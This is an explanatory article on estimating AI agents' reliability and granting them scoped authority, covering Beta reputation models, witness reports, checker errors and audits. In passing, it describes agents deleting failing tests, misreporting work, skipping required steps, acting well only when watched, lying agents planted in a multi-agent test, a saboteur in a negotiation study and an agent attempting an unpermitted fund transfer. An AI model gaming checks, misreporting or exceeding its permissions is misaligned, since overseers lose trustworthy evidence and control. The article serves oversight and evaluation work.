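# Reputation and trust scores for AI agents: granting authority by scope

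## What a trust score measures and what it is used for

A trust score for an AI agent is a number, ideally given with its uncertainty, that uses the agent's record to estimate how likely it is to do a task acceptably. People and programs use the score to decide which tasks the agent gets, which tools and data it can access, and how much of its work someone still has to check. An agent here is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by, for example, editing files, moving money or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers.

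Companies want trust scores largely because of the volume of work agents do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes each week, and that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents. A score is of little use when people review every change, but a company that wants to review fewer has to choose which ones to skip, and the agent's record is the obvious basis for that choice.

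### An office agent and its record

Take an invented case. A small company runs an office agent that sorts support tickets, changes code and prepares refunds. Until now the agent has needed the owner's approval for each refund. The owner must decide whether it may issue refunds alone, and has this record to go on:

| Kind of work | Attempts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 500 | 480 | 96% |
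| Code changes | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Refunds | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All work | 553 | 528 | 95.5% |

The type of work with the highest success rate has the fewest recorded attempts. Both a very reliable agent and a mediocre one on a lucky run could succeed three times out of three, so a usable score needs to include a measure of its uncertainty, usually calculated with the Beta distribution. The pooled figure of 95.5% is based on plenty of data, but nine tenths of it comes from tickets, and the owner is asking about refunds.

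The owner here is the assessor, the person, organisation or program that scores an agent and relies on the score. Each of the first three rows is a scope, a bounded class of work for which a score or permission holds. A scope is defined by the kind of task, tools, data and stakes. The last row would yield a global score, one number applied to everything the agent does, while a scoped score applies only to the work in its row. Authority is what the agent may do without prior approval, and the office agent currently has none over refunds.

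People routinely restrict trust by scope. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, gave the example of a brother he would trust to drive him to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. Hsu and colleagues write the restriction into a formal claim about each agent, which lists how autonomously it works, in what domain, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. The coding agent in their appendix may read code, run tests and open a request to change the code, but it may not merge the change, deploy it or access passwords and keys. Its claim lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

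They also decline to reduce the claim to a single number. Failing a safety minimum blocks their certificate, however good the average performance is. This is a fair objection to using a score alone, because the office agent would still have 528 correct out of 553 if one of its 25 failures had wiped the customer database. An assessor can answer the objection by keeping the score and setting separate hard limits.

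### Identity, credentials, reputation and authority

People easily confuse four questions about an agent: who it is, what others certify about it, how it has behaved, and what it may do. This is partly because the same technical systems often handle several of them at once.

An agent needs an identity before it can have a reputation, because a record is useless if nobody can tell whose it is. A cryptographic key can show that the agent asking for work today is the one that asked yesterday, but not how yesterday's work turned out. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, observes that the web's existing certificates authenticate domains but don't cover conduct. ERC-8004 therefore keeps one registry for identities, another for reputation, and a third for validation, where other parties record checks of an agent's work.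 Software, like people, can confuse a name with a record. In the tests of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the displayed identity could determine which agent an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to other agents) trusted.

A credential is another party's signed statement that the agent has some attribute, such as having passed a test or belonging to a certain firm. Reputation cannot replace it. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) points out that models that estimate reliability from past dealings cannot verify that an agent has the qualification or institutional authorisation a particular task requires. Credentials are also incomplete, since a certificate issued in March records only what an examiner found then and does not cover the agent's later work.

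The word "credential" can also refer to a document that certifies a permission. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) traces how designers of digital certificates long ago separated authorisation from identity, then proposes credentials in which an owner declares the scope within which the agent's outputs bind the owner. A counterparty can learn from such a credential what the agent may do, but not whether the agent does it well. An assessor therefore has to check which kind of credential an agent presents.

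An agent's reputation is the record of its past conduct available to others, including reports by third parties. In lecture slides, Jøsang (2009) quoted the dictionary definition of reputation as what people generally say or believe about someone's character or standing. What people say can be wrong, and the agent being assessed has an interest in making it flattering. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, treats reputation as public and trust as private. Two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same history if one needs an agent for translation and the other needs one to run a hospital's scheduling.

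Authority is the remaining question, and good answers to the other three do not settle it. Hsu and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank agent that clears up payments that have gone wrong. The vendor's tests show that it reconciles accounts reliably, but the bank does not permit it to move funds. When the agent attempts a transfer, the control software blocks the call and logs it.

### Competence and integrity

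A person can fail someone who relies on them because they can't do the job, or because they can but do something else. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), one of the most cited papers on trust at work, builds on this distinction. It traces trustworthiness to ability within a specific domain, benevolence towards the person who trusts, and integrity, which it defines as adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable.

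For software agents, competence and integrity are the useful qualities to measure. Competence is the ability to do the task. Integrity has a narrower meaning than it does for people: the disposition to follow instructions and report truthfully. Benevolence is harder to apply because it concerns what the other party wants for you, and a log of tickets shows little of that. An office agent that files a billing complaint under "technical" because it misread the message has a competence problem. If it never opened the message but logged that it had, it has an integrity problem, even if the label is right.

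The counts in the table mostly measure competence. The checker is the test, program, model or person that decides whether a piece of work counts as a success. If it only looks for passing tests, it will record a success even when the agent deleted a test that would have failed. One of the 45 good code changes could have passed this way, and neither 45 out of 50 nor a larger count of the same kind can rule that out. Tomašev and colleagues complain that work passed between AI agents is currently too opaque for an overseer to tell incompetence from malice. The distinction matters for the refund decision because an incompetent agent may need a narrower job or a second look at hard cases, whereas an agent that misreports its work damages the evidence the owner would use to detect the problem.

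Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Much of what looks like trust in agents is this kind of cooperation. An owner can let an agent issue refunds without trusting it if the payment system refuses any refund above 20 dollars and the owner can reverse the rest.

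### From evidence to estimate to decision

"Trust" has two common meanings. Some writers use it for a belief about what another party will do, while Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party's actions, even when one cannot monitor or control them. The difference matters throughout this subject because a trust score expresses the belief as a number, while granting authority means acting on the willingness.

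Systems that use trust scores follow the same three steps, whatever mathematics they use. First, they collect evidence, which may be direct (outcomes the assessor observed or checked itself) or may come from witness reports (other parties' statements about the agent's conduct). They then turn this evidence into an estimate, expressed as a score. Finally, they make a decision based on the score and facts about the task, above all how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it.

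The stakes of a task should not affect the estimate of an agent's reliability. If the owner of an office agent raises its refund limit from 20 dollars to 20,000, the agent is as reliable as before, but the owner should want much better evidence before letting it act unsupervised. Tomašev and colleagues are slightly inconsistent here, defining trust first as a degree of belief in an agent and shortly afterwards as a threshold that the assessor sets. They are clearer about how trust affects the decision. Agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention, so the assessor monitors less as trust rises. This reduction in monitoring is the reason to have a score, but it also makes an inflated score dangerous, because the assessor has dropped the checks that would have caught the error.

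### Where the idea came from

Marsh's thesis, submitted at the University of Stirling in 1994, was an early attempt to give artificial agents a notion of trust that they could calculate with. Marsh distinguished an agent's basic trust, its general readiness to trust anyone, from its general trust in a particular other agent, and both of these from situational trust, which concerns that agent in a particular situation. All three run from −1, complete distrust, up to but never reaching +1. He left out +1 because he thought that blind trust involves no consideration of the other party and so is not trust. The central formula is

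situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

and the agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

The estimate of general trust comes from past experience in similar situations. An optimist takes the highest value it remembers, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the mean. In the refund case, with invented values of 0.8 for utility, 0.9 for importance and 0.75 for general trust, situational trust is 0.54. If the owner puts the risk at 0.6 and the agent's competence at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.43, so the agent gets the job. If the owner puts the risk at 0.8 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.58, which is above the agent's situational trust, and the agent doesn't get the job.

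The formulas have obvious defects, many of which Marsh tabulated himself. Two negative inputs multiply into a positive trust value, and the threshold becomes infinite when competence and trust sum to zero. A deeper problem is that Marsh asked readers to treat trust values as subjective probabilities, yet situational trust rises with the importance of the job even when the other agent has not changed. The overall design lasted despite these flaws. In it, remembered experience yields a number for a particular situation, and a threshold turns that number into a choice.

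Online markets developed a simpler version on a far larger scale. In the basic design that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd described in a 2007 survey, the parties to a transaction rate each other, the system aggregates the ratings into a score, and strangers consult the score before dealing with each other. They noted that the ratings have the useful side effect of giving sellers who know about them a reason to behave well. With AI agents, that incentive applies to the company behind the agent, and whether it changes the agent's own conduct depends on how its developers respond.

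Meanwhile, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact, began studying deceptive programs. PosoMAS's *Bibliography for Trust and Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* lists Marsh's thesis among the seminal works, along with a 2000 paper by Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos on detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies, a 2002 computational model of trust and reputation by Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, and a 2004 article on trust in multi-agent systems by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings.

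The question returned when language-model agents began to deal with agents that belonged to somebody else. When one developer builds the orchestrator and all its helpers, the developer knows what each agent can do and mostly hard-codes who does what. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to change as agents act for different users and companies, with objectives that the other side cannot see. An agent with a task may then do it alone, pass it to a helper whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent that has earned its trust, or try one it has never dealt with. The ERC-8004 standard is meant to make the last option workable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes the standard as requiring more assurance when more value is at risk. Ratings from earlier clients may be enough for a low-value task, while a high-value task can require a third party to run the work again with its own money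 at stake.

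## Estimating reliability from successes and failures

The usual way to turn the office agent's record into a score is to assume that, for each kind of work, every attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p. Three correct refunds out of three make a p of 0.9 more plausible than a p of 0.3, though they rule out neither. The Beta model calculates how plausible each value of p is, and the score comes from the result.

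### The Beta model

The owner starts with a prior, which is a weighting of the possible values of p before any outcomes are in. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. The next step is to work out how well each value predicts the record. If the success rate is p, the probability of seeing r successes and s failures, in the order in which they happened, is

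pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ

Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each value by this probability and rescales the resulting curve so that the area under it is 1. Statisticians call this curve the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, or Beta(r + 1, s + 1) for short. Its mean is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

For the refund record, r = 3 and s = 0, so the curve is 4p³, where the factor of 4 makes the area under the curve equal 1. Averaging p over that curve gives 4/5, or 0.80, which matches the formula. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with no record therefore scores 0.5, and the two imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate.

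In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used this formula to rate participants in online trade. The statistics were standard, but they objected that most reputation systems of the time were ad hoc, and that eBay, for example, simply added up numbers. They also let r and s be fractions, so a half-satisfied buyer adds 0.5 to each, and suggested giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller could not gain much from trivial sales. An owner could similarly give a 500-dollar refund more weight than a 5-dollar one. But large weights exaggerate how much evidence the assessor has. If the first correct refund has a weight of 100, it raises the mean to 0.99.

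### Why the lower bound matters more than the mean

For the office agent the model gives these results:

| Kind of work | Record | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 480 of 500 | 0.958 | 0.94 |
| Code changes | 45 of 50 | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| Refunds | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The 5% lower bound is the value of p with 5% of the curve's area below it. If the model's assumptions hold, the owner can be 95% sure that the true rate is higher. For refunds, the area below x is x⁴, which equals 0.05 when x is about 0.47.

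An agent with 79 successes and 19 failures would also have a mean of 0.80, but its lower bound would be 0.73. The two agents are equally good choices for a single refund, because the mean is the model's probability that the next attempt succeeds. But the owner is considering a standing permission, and every refund under it depends on the same unknown p. Over 100 refunds, both agents should make about 20 mistakes on average. There is a one in twenty chance that the newer agent's true rate implies more than 52 mistakes, and the same chance that the established agent's implies more than about 27. The owner can also narrow the uncertainty with little effort by approving refunds by hand for a while longer.

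Choosing among several agents makes the mean even less safe to rely on. An agent that gets only 60% of refunds right has about a 22% chance of getting its first three right. If a company tests a hundred such agents on three refunds each and keeps those with perfect records, it will keep about 22, each with a mean score of 0.80.

Lower bounds penalize newcomers, whose short records make it hard to get the work they need to build longer ones. For low-stakes, reversible tasks, the mean may well be the better guide. The uniform prior is also rather pessimistic for a modern agent, since it treats success rates of 10% and 90% as equally likely. The owner could start from a more optimistic prior based on the agent's ticket record, but that would mean borrowing evidence from a different task, and success at sorting tickets may be weak evidence of how well the agent handles refunds.

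### Forgetting old evidence

The counts so far give a ticket from last year the same weight as one from this morning. Suppose the vendor ships a bad update and the ticket agent starts to fail every time. After k failures its mean is 481 ÷ (502 + k), which doesn't fall below 0.8 until the 100th failure in a row. If the agent had a longer record of success, the drop would take even more failures.

Jøsang and Ismail dealt with this by means of a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the assessor multiplies the old r and s each time a new outcome arrives:

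new r = factor × old r + 1 after a success, or factor × old r after a failure

and the same for s with the roles swapped. A factor of 1 forgets nothing, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest outcome. In between, the total evidence can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − factor), so a factor of 0.9 gives an effective memory of ten outcomes. The ticket agent's 500 outcomes shrink to roughly 9.6 successes and 0.4 failures. After one failure the mean is just above 0.80, and after two it is 0.73.

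| Factor | Effective memory | Failures in a row before the ticket mean falls below 0.8 | Highest possible mean | Highest possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 100 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 outcomes | 18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 10 outcomes | 2 | 0.917 | 0.76 |

The last two columns show the drawback. Under a factor of 0.9, an agent that never fails accumulates at most ten successes, so its mean, with the two imaginary outcomes added, cannot exceed 11/12. Its lower bound would stay at 0.76 even after a million perfect tickets, so an owner who required a bound of 0.95 before granting a permission could never grant it.

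A short memory also produces false alarms. With a factor of 0.9, two failures within eight tickets of each other push an otherwise clean score below 0.8. An agent with a steady 96% success rate would fall below 0.8 about five times in 500 tickets by luck alone. An assessor therefore has to balance noticing a real change quickly against ignoring bad luck, and a sensible factor depends on how often the agent really changes. The assessor can also keep a long memory for the score and a separate short one as an alarm, though this is not part of the Beta model.

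### Adding reports from witnesses

With only three refunds on record, the owner might ask other companies that use the same agent for their results. If their reports are honest and the outcomes are all separate, the owner can add up everyone's successes and failures and put the totals into the formula.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) adds a rule for when to ask witnesses. It defines confidence as the share of the Beta curve that lies within a chosen margin of the mean. With a margin of 0.1, confidence in the office agent is nearly 1 for tickets, 0.98 for code and 0.42 for refunds. If the owner requires 0.95, the assessor asks witnesses only about refunds. The rule limits asking because, when the assessor already has plenty of direct evidence, a misleading report may do more harm than an honest one does good.

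An assessor can treat witness reports like its own observations only if the agent behaves the same way towards everyone and the witnesses report truthfully. Teacy and colleagues expected both conditions to fail often. An agent may put more effort into work for a valued client, a partner may exaggerate the agent's success, and a competitor may play it down. The witnesses and the assessor must also agree on what counts as a success.

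Many earlier systems handled bad reports by discarding those that deviated from the majority, which works only while most witnesses are honest. TRAVOS instead measures how accurate each witness's past reports were, and adjusts or ignores reports from witnesses with a poor history. The assessor needs some experience of its own, since it can only check a witness's reports against outcomes it later observed.

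Jøsang and Ismail discounted witnesses through subjective logic, a system that Jøsang had developed for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. It splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In terms of the counts they are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The owner's opinion about refunds is 0.6 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.4 uncertainty. For tickets, the uncertainty is only 0.004. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives the Beta mean, so the two descriptions contain the same information.

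The split is useful when the assessor only partly trusts a witness. Suppose another company reports 40 correct refunds out of 40, and the owner has found six of its past reports accurate and two inaccurate. The owner's belief in the company as a witness is 6/10. Discounting multiplies the company's belief and disbelief about the agent by 0.6 and assigns the rest to uncertainty. The 40 reported successes then count as about 2.7. Added to the owner's own three successes, they raise the mean from 0.80 to 0.87 and the lower bound from 0.47 to 0.64. If the owner had trusted the report fully, the lower bound would have been 0.93.

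Doubts about the witness therefore count as ignorance about the agent. This seems right, since praise from an unreliable source is no evidence that the agent is bad. The formula also limits how much one witness can contribute. With six accurate reports and two inaccurate ones, this company could claim a million correct refunds and still add fewer than three successes. But the limit applies to each witness separately, so a party that controls many witnesses can get around it.

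### When the assumptions fail

The lower bound is reliable only to the extent that outcomes are independent, the success rate is stable and the labels are correct.

Software agents' failures tend to cluster, because the same input leads to the same mistake. If the 500 tickets arrived in 50 batches of ten near-identical messages, and the agent got each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, the owner would have seen only 50 independent outcomes. The mean would fall slightly, from 0.958 to 0.942, but the lower bound would drop from 0.94 to 0.88. Witnesses' reports also need to be independent. Jøsang and Ismail warned against counting the same feedback twice, which happens easily when two companies repeat what a third told them.

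There is little reason to assume that a language model has a stable success rate. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes overseeing agents with the help of a blockchain, notes that such agents' reliability can vary substantially with the prompt, the context, the tools and the shared task. Suppose the ticket agent's 480 successes in 500 tickets consist of 441 of 450 in English and 39 of 50 in other languages. If the company expands abroad and half its tickets arrive in other languages, the success rate falls from 96% to 88%, even though the agent has not changed. Forgetting old outcomes helps only after the failures have started. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, it may be better to reset most of the record at once, since the old outcomes describe a different system.

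More data doesn't correct for wrong labels. As results accumulate, the score approaches the rate at which the checker approves the agent's work rather than the agent's true success rate, and the assessor becomes more certain of the wrong number.

### A test with lying agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Beta scores to protect a group of language-model agents from dishonest members. In its system, RAPS, each agent declares which kinds of message it can handle, and software passes messages to agents whose declarations match. Each agent also has a watchdog, a language model that checks the work of the agents that agent passes messages to. The watchdog records 1 for misbehaviour, such as a factual error or misuse of a tool, and 0 for useful work. RAPS uses these marks to update a Beta distribution with a forgetting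 factor of 0.9, so a higher mean score indicates more misbehaviour. Agents stop sending messages to any peer whose score reaches 0.7. Starting from the uniform prior, one bad mark raises a peer's score to 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.77, which excludes it.

The test used 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Li and colleagues secretly instructed some of the agents to lie. They compared RAPS with the same system without its reputation layer and with eight versions of other systems for coordinating agents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the best of those other systems.

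| Truthful and lying agents | RAPS with reputation | RAPS without reputation | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

When no agents lie, the reputation layer improves the score by two questions out of 153, which could easily be noise. When three of five agents lie, it improves the score by 76 questions, which is too large a difference to plausibly be noise.

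It is less clear how much of the gain comes from accumulated reputation. The published algorithm resets every score to the uniform prior at the start of each question and by default allows only five rounds of messages. If the experiments followed it, no agent built up much history, and the watchdog's check of the latest message may account for most of the gain. A comparison with a watchdog that has no memory would settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report one. They also acknowledge a cold-start problem, since liars can do damage before anyone has collected evidence against them.

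The liars were also easy to exclude. They lied consistently, on questions that a single copy of the model answered correctly 81.7% of the time on its own, so the watchdog could often recognise a wrong answer by itself. An agent that lied rarely, or only on questions the watchdog couldn't answer correctly, would be much harder to exclude. RAPS can also use witness reports, and it flags those that differ too much from the assessor's own view. The experiments only compare results with and without the whole reputation layer, so they don't show whether the reports help.

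### A test with negotiating agents

In RAPS the score directly controls who receives a message. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive scores and must decide how to use them. Five agents negotiate over a project, choosing one of four options on each of five issues. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's, within 15 rounds. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail. The other four are honest, and every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four. The same five agents play 20 games in a row, and each carries only its trust scores for the others from one game to the next.

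In the beta version, the agent reads the transcript after each game and counts positive and negative observations about each party, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal. Firm bargaining and rejections alone do not count against anyone. Ordinary code then computes the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Sarker and colleagues compared this with two methods that leave the arithmetic to the language model, one using a fixed rubric of five measures and the other letting the model choose its own criteria. They ran each condition ten times, for a total of 200 games, and focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast in their reasoning modes. The other models they tried either agreed in over 94% of games without any trust scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

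The beta scores in this study always stay between 1/12 and 11/12 because of forgetting and two other design choices. Sarker and colleagues rescale the observations so that each game adds at most one unit of evidence. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the total stays below ten. They also keep the two imaginary outcomes of the uniform prior at full strength, so the limits are (0 + 1) ÷ 12 and (10 + 1) ÷ 12. RAPS uses the same factor but lets the prior fade along with the evidence, so its scores can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. These extreme scores still rest on about ten outcomes, so they don't indicate greater certainty.

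The limits had little effect in practice because the scores stayed well inside them. By the end of the 20 games, honest agents had average scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51. The saboteur stayed near the neutral 0.5 because the agents reported much less negative evidence about it than positive evidence about the others. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the scores without forgetting, the gap between honest agents and the saboteur grew only from 0.27 to 0.30, and the agents ranked the saboteur last in 89.8% of assessments instead of 91.0%. This was a weak test of forgetting, however, because the saboteur never changed sides.

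The beta scores did well as estimates. In the main setting, where two of the four honest agents were stubborn bargainers, Gemini and Grok ranked the saboteur last in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Each rival method was better for one model and worse for the other. The beta method was less dependable outside these two models. With Grok without reasoning, it ranked the saboteur last in only 74.4% of assessments. One advantage of the method was its shared definition of trust. When Grok chose its own criteria under instructions for using trust, stubborn bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The stubborn agents often took its constant rejections as a sign of reliability, confusing predictability with trust as Mayer and colleagues had warned.

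Good estimates did not by themselves lead to more deals. Without instructions for using the scores, neither model reached significantly more agreements than it did with no scores at all, under any of the three methods. The results for Grok in the second setting, with one stubborn bargainer, show what was missing:

| What the honest agents received | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
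| Beta scores, no instructions | 35.5% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with instructions | 55.5% |
| Beta scores from the runs without instructions, now with instructions | 66.0% |
| Beta scores formed and used with instructions | 68.5% |

The agents in the fifth row had the same scores as those in the second row but agreed 30.5 points more often, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, because they were told how to use trust when they proposed and voted. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the loss that comes from using available scores poorly. The instructions brought no significant gain when the scores were fixed or random.

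Most failures happened because an honest agent didn't account for how the votes would add up. A deal survives one rejection but not two, so when the saboteur votes no, a single no vote from an honest agent blocks it. In the main setting, about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores included a proposal that was acceptable to all four honest agents but failed in this way. The honest agent that voted no had usually identified the saboteur, but only 0.8% of cases had private reasoning showing that it realised its own vote was decisive. Instructions didn't fix this in Gemini, which disregarded its trust scores in most of these decisions and did not improve significantly. Yet Gemini's best scores in the main setting identified the saboteur in 98.1% of assessments, slightly more often than Grok's best scores, which did so in 97.4%.

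## What counts as evidence about an agent

The Beta model treats each success or failure as a fact, but a program, a human reviewer, a judging model or a customer first had to decide whether the ticket, code change or refund was correct. An assessor can also look at how the agent did the work.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome a program checks | Whether the end state matches what the test looks for | Effort to build, almost nothing to run | The test's author, and an agent that can edit the test |
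| Correction by a human reviewer | What an informed person would change | Skilled time for every item | The reviewer, and an agent whose mistakes look plausible |
| Grade from a judging model | Whether the work seems to meet a written standard | Little per item | The standard's author, the judge's vendor, and text hidden in the work |
| Rating by a customer or another agent | Whether the recipient was pleased | Almost nothing | Anyone who can submit a rating |
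| Trace of conduct | How the agent reached the result | Logging, and rules for reading the logs | Whoever decides what to log and reward |

Automated checks give the firmest evidence where they apply. A script can confirm that a $40 refund reached the right customer only once and that no other account changed. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used such checks to test Fo, a personal assistant made by their employer, Wajo. They built a simulated world of businesses with their own websites, inboxes and phone lines. After each errand, software checked the businesses' records and the mailboxes, then the log of the agent's actions. AI models judged only what these checks could not settle.

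An agent's log matters because the agent can reach the correct end state while breaking a rule. Suppose an office agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund but skips that step. The money may still reach the right person, and a check of the final balance will record a success. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success."

A human reviewer can catch the skipped step and judge how much it matters. But at two minutes each, the office agent's 500 tickets would take nearly 17 hours to review. Reviewers are also open to suggestion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used human labels to check a model that judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The labelling form showed the model's verdict, which the paper acknowledges biases people towards agreeing with it.

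A judging model is cheap enough to grade everything, but its grades are useful only if the grading form has categories for the right problems and somebody acts on the results. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judging model had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. But its form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 were recorded under brand voice. The gate did not use the grades, and failed a conversation only if the agent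 crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule.

Ratings show whether the recipient was pleased, which doesn't always mean the agent acted correctly. For example, a customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably give the agent five stars. Ratings are also easy to fake.

### A checker that passes bad work

Suppose the office agent's true reliability on code changes is 0.70, and its tests pass every good change and half of the bad ones. Out of 100 changes, all 70 good ones and 15 of the 30 bad ones pass, so the observed pass rate is 0.85.

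More results only make the owner more confident in this wrong number. At an 85% pass rate, the 5% lower bound is about 0.78 after 100 changes, 0.83 after 1,000 and 0.84 after 10,000.

If the owner knows how often the checker errs, the estimate can be repaired with a little algebra. The checker's sensitivity is the share of good work it passes, here 1. Its specificity is the share of bad work it rejects, here 0.5. The expected pass rate is then

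pass rate = sensitivity × reliability + (1 − specificity) × (1 − reliability)

and solving for reliability gives

reliability = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the code changes, the formula gives (0.85 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.70, the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using results from an imperfect test.

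Checkers also reject good work, so a pass rate can understate an agent's reliability as well as overstate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judging model that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overrates any agent whose true reliability is below 0.75 and underrates any agent above that. An agent at 0.50 gets a pass rate of 0.60, while an agent at 0.95 gets 0.87, so a gap of 45 points shrinks to 27. Even a perfect agent would pass only 90% of the time, so no agent could meet an owner's requirement of a 0.95 pass rate from this judge.

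### Why occasional strict audits are needed

The pass rate alone is not enough to determine the checker's error rates. A pass rate of 0.85 could come from a flawless checker and an agent that is right 85% of the time, or from a checker that makes mistakes and an agent with a different success rate. To tell which, an auditor has to examine a sample of the work by a better method, such as reading each code change line by line and running it on a copy of the live system. The sample must include work that passed, because that is where the missed failures are. The auditor should also choose it at random and without warning, in case the agent behaves well only when it is being assessed.

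Suppose the owner has 1,000 pass-or-fail results from the checker and strictly audits 100 further changes. With a true reliability of 0.70, the audit should find about 70 good changes and 30 bad ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives these 95% margins of error:

| How the owner estimates reliability | Margin |
|---|---|
| Audit alone | ±0.09 |
| Audit used to correct a checker that rejects 50% of bad work and passes all good work | ±0.12 |
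| Audit used to correct a checker that rejects 90% of bad work and passes 95% of good work | ±0.07 |

With the weak checker, the owner would do better to ignore the 1,000 automatic results and use only the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the problem to the formula's denominator, which approaches zero as the checker gets worse, so small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the answer. A gate like the coffee company's, which let every conversation through, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The denominator is then exactly zero and, as Zhang, Wang and Lei point out, no correction can recover the true rate.

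A good agent is harder to audit because it makes so few mistakes. If the ticket agent is right 96% of the time, an audit of 100 tickets will turn up about four mistakes, far too few to measure how often the checker misses one. The catalogue study had this problem with a set of film recommendations that included only three labelled examples of items outside the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that set came out below zero. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling at least ten good and ten bad items first, then labelling more from whichever group contributes more to the uncertainty. An owner could also plant mistakes and count how many the checker catches, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

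The owner can measure the checker once and use the result for every agent only if the checker has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose a second coding agent is also right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler, so 70% of them pass the tests. Its pass rate is 0.91, and the correction based on the first agent puts its accuracy at 0.82 instead of 0.70. An update to the agent or the checker can cause the same problem, so one audit at the start isn't enough.

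### Scoring conduct instead of results

An assessor with no good checker can still look at how the agent behaved. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a score built entirely on records of that behavior. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and this version expires in March 2027.

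In the proposal, control software sits between the agent and its tools. Before each action, the agent declares what it wants to do and how confident it is. The software permits or refuses the action under the owner's policy, then adds a signed entry to a log that the agent cannot alter. Five measures come from the log:

| Measure | What raises it | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Declaring high confidence in actions that the policy then permits | 0.30 |
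| Judgment | Asking for help when a person then stops, redirects or carefully approves the action | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness | Sessions that end with the goal achieved | 0.20 |
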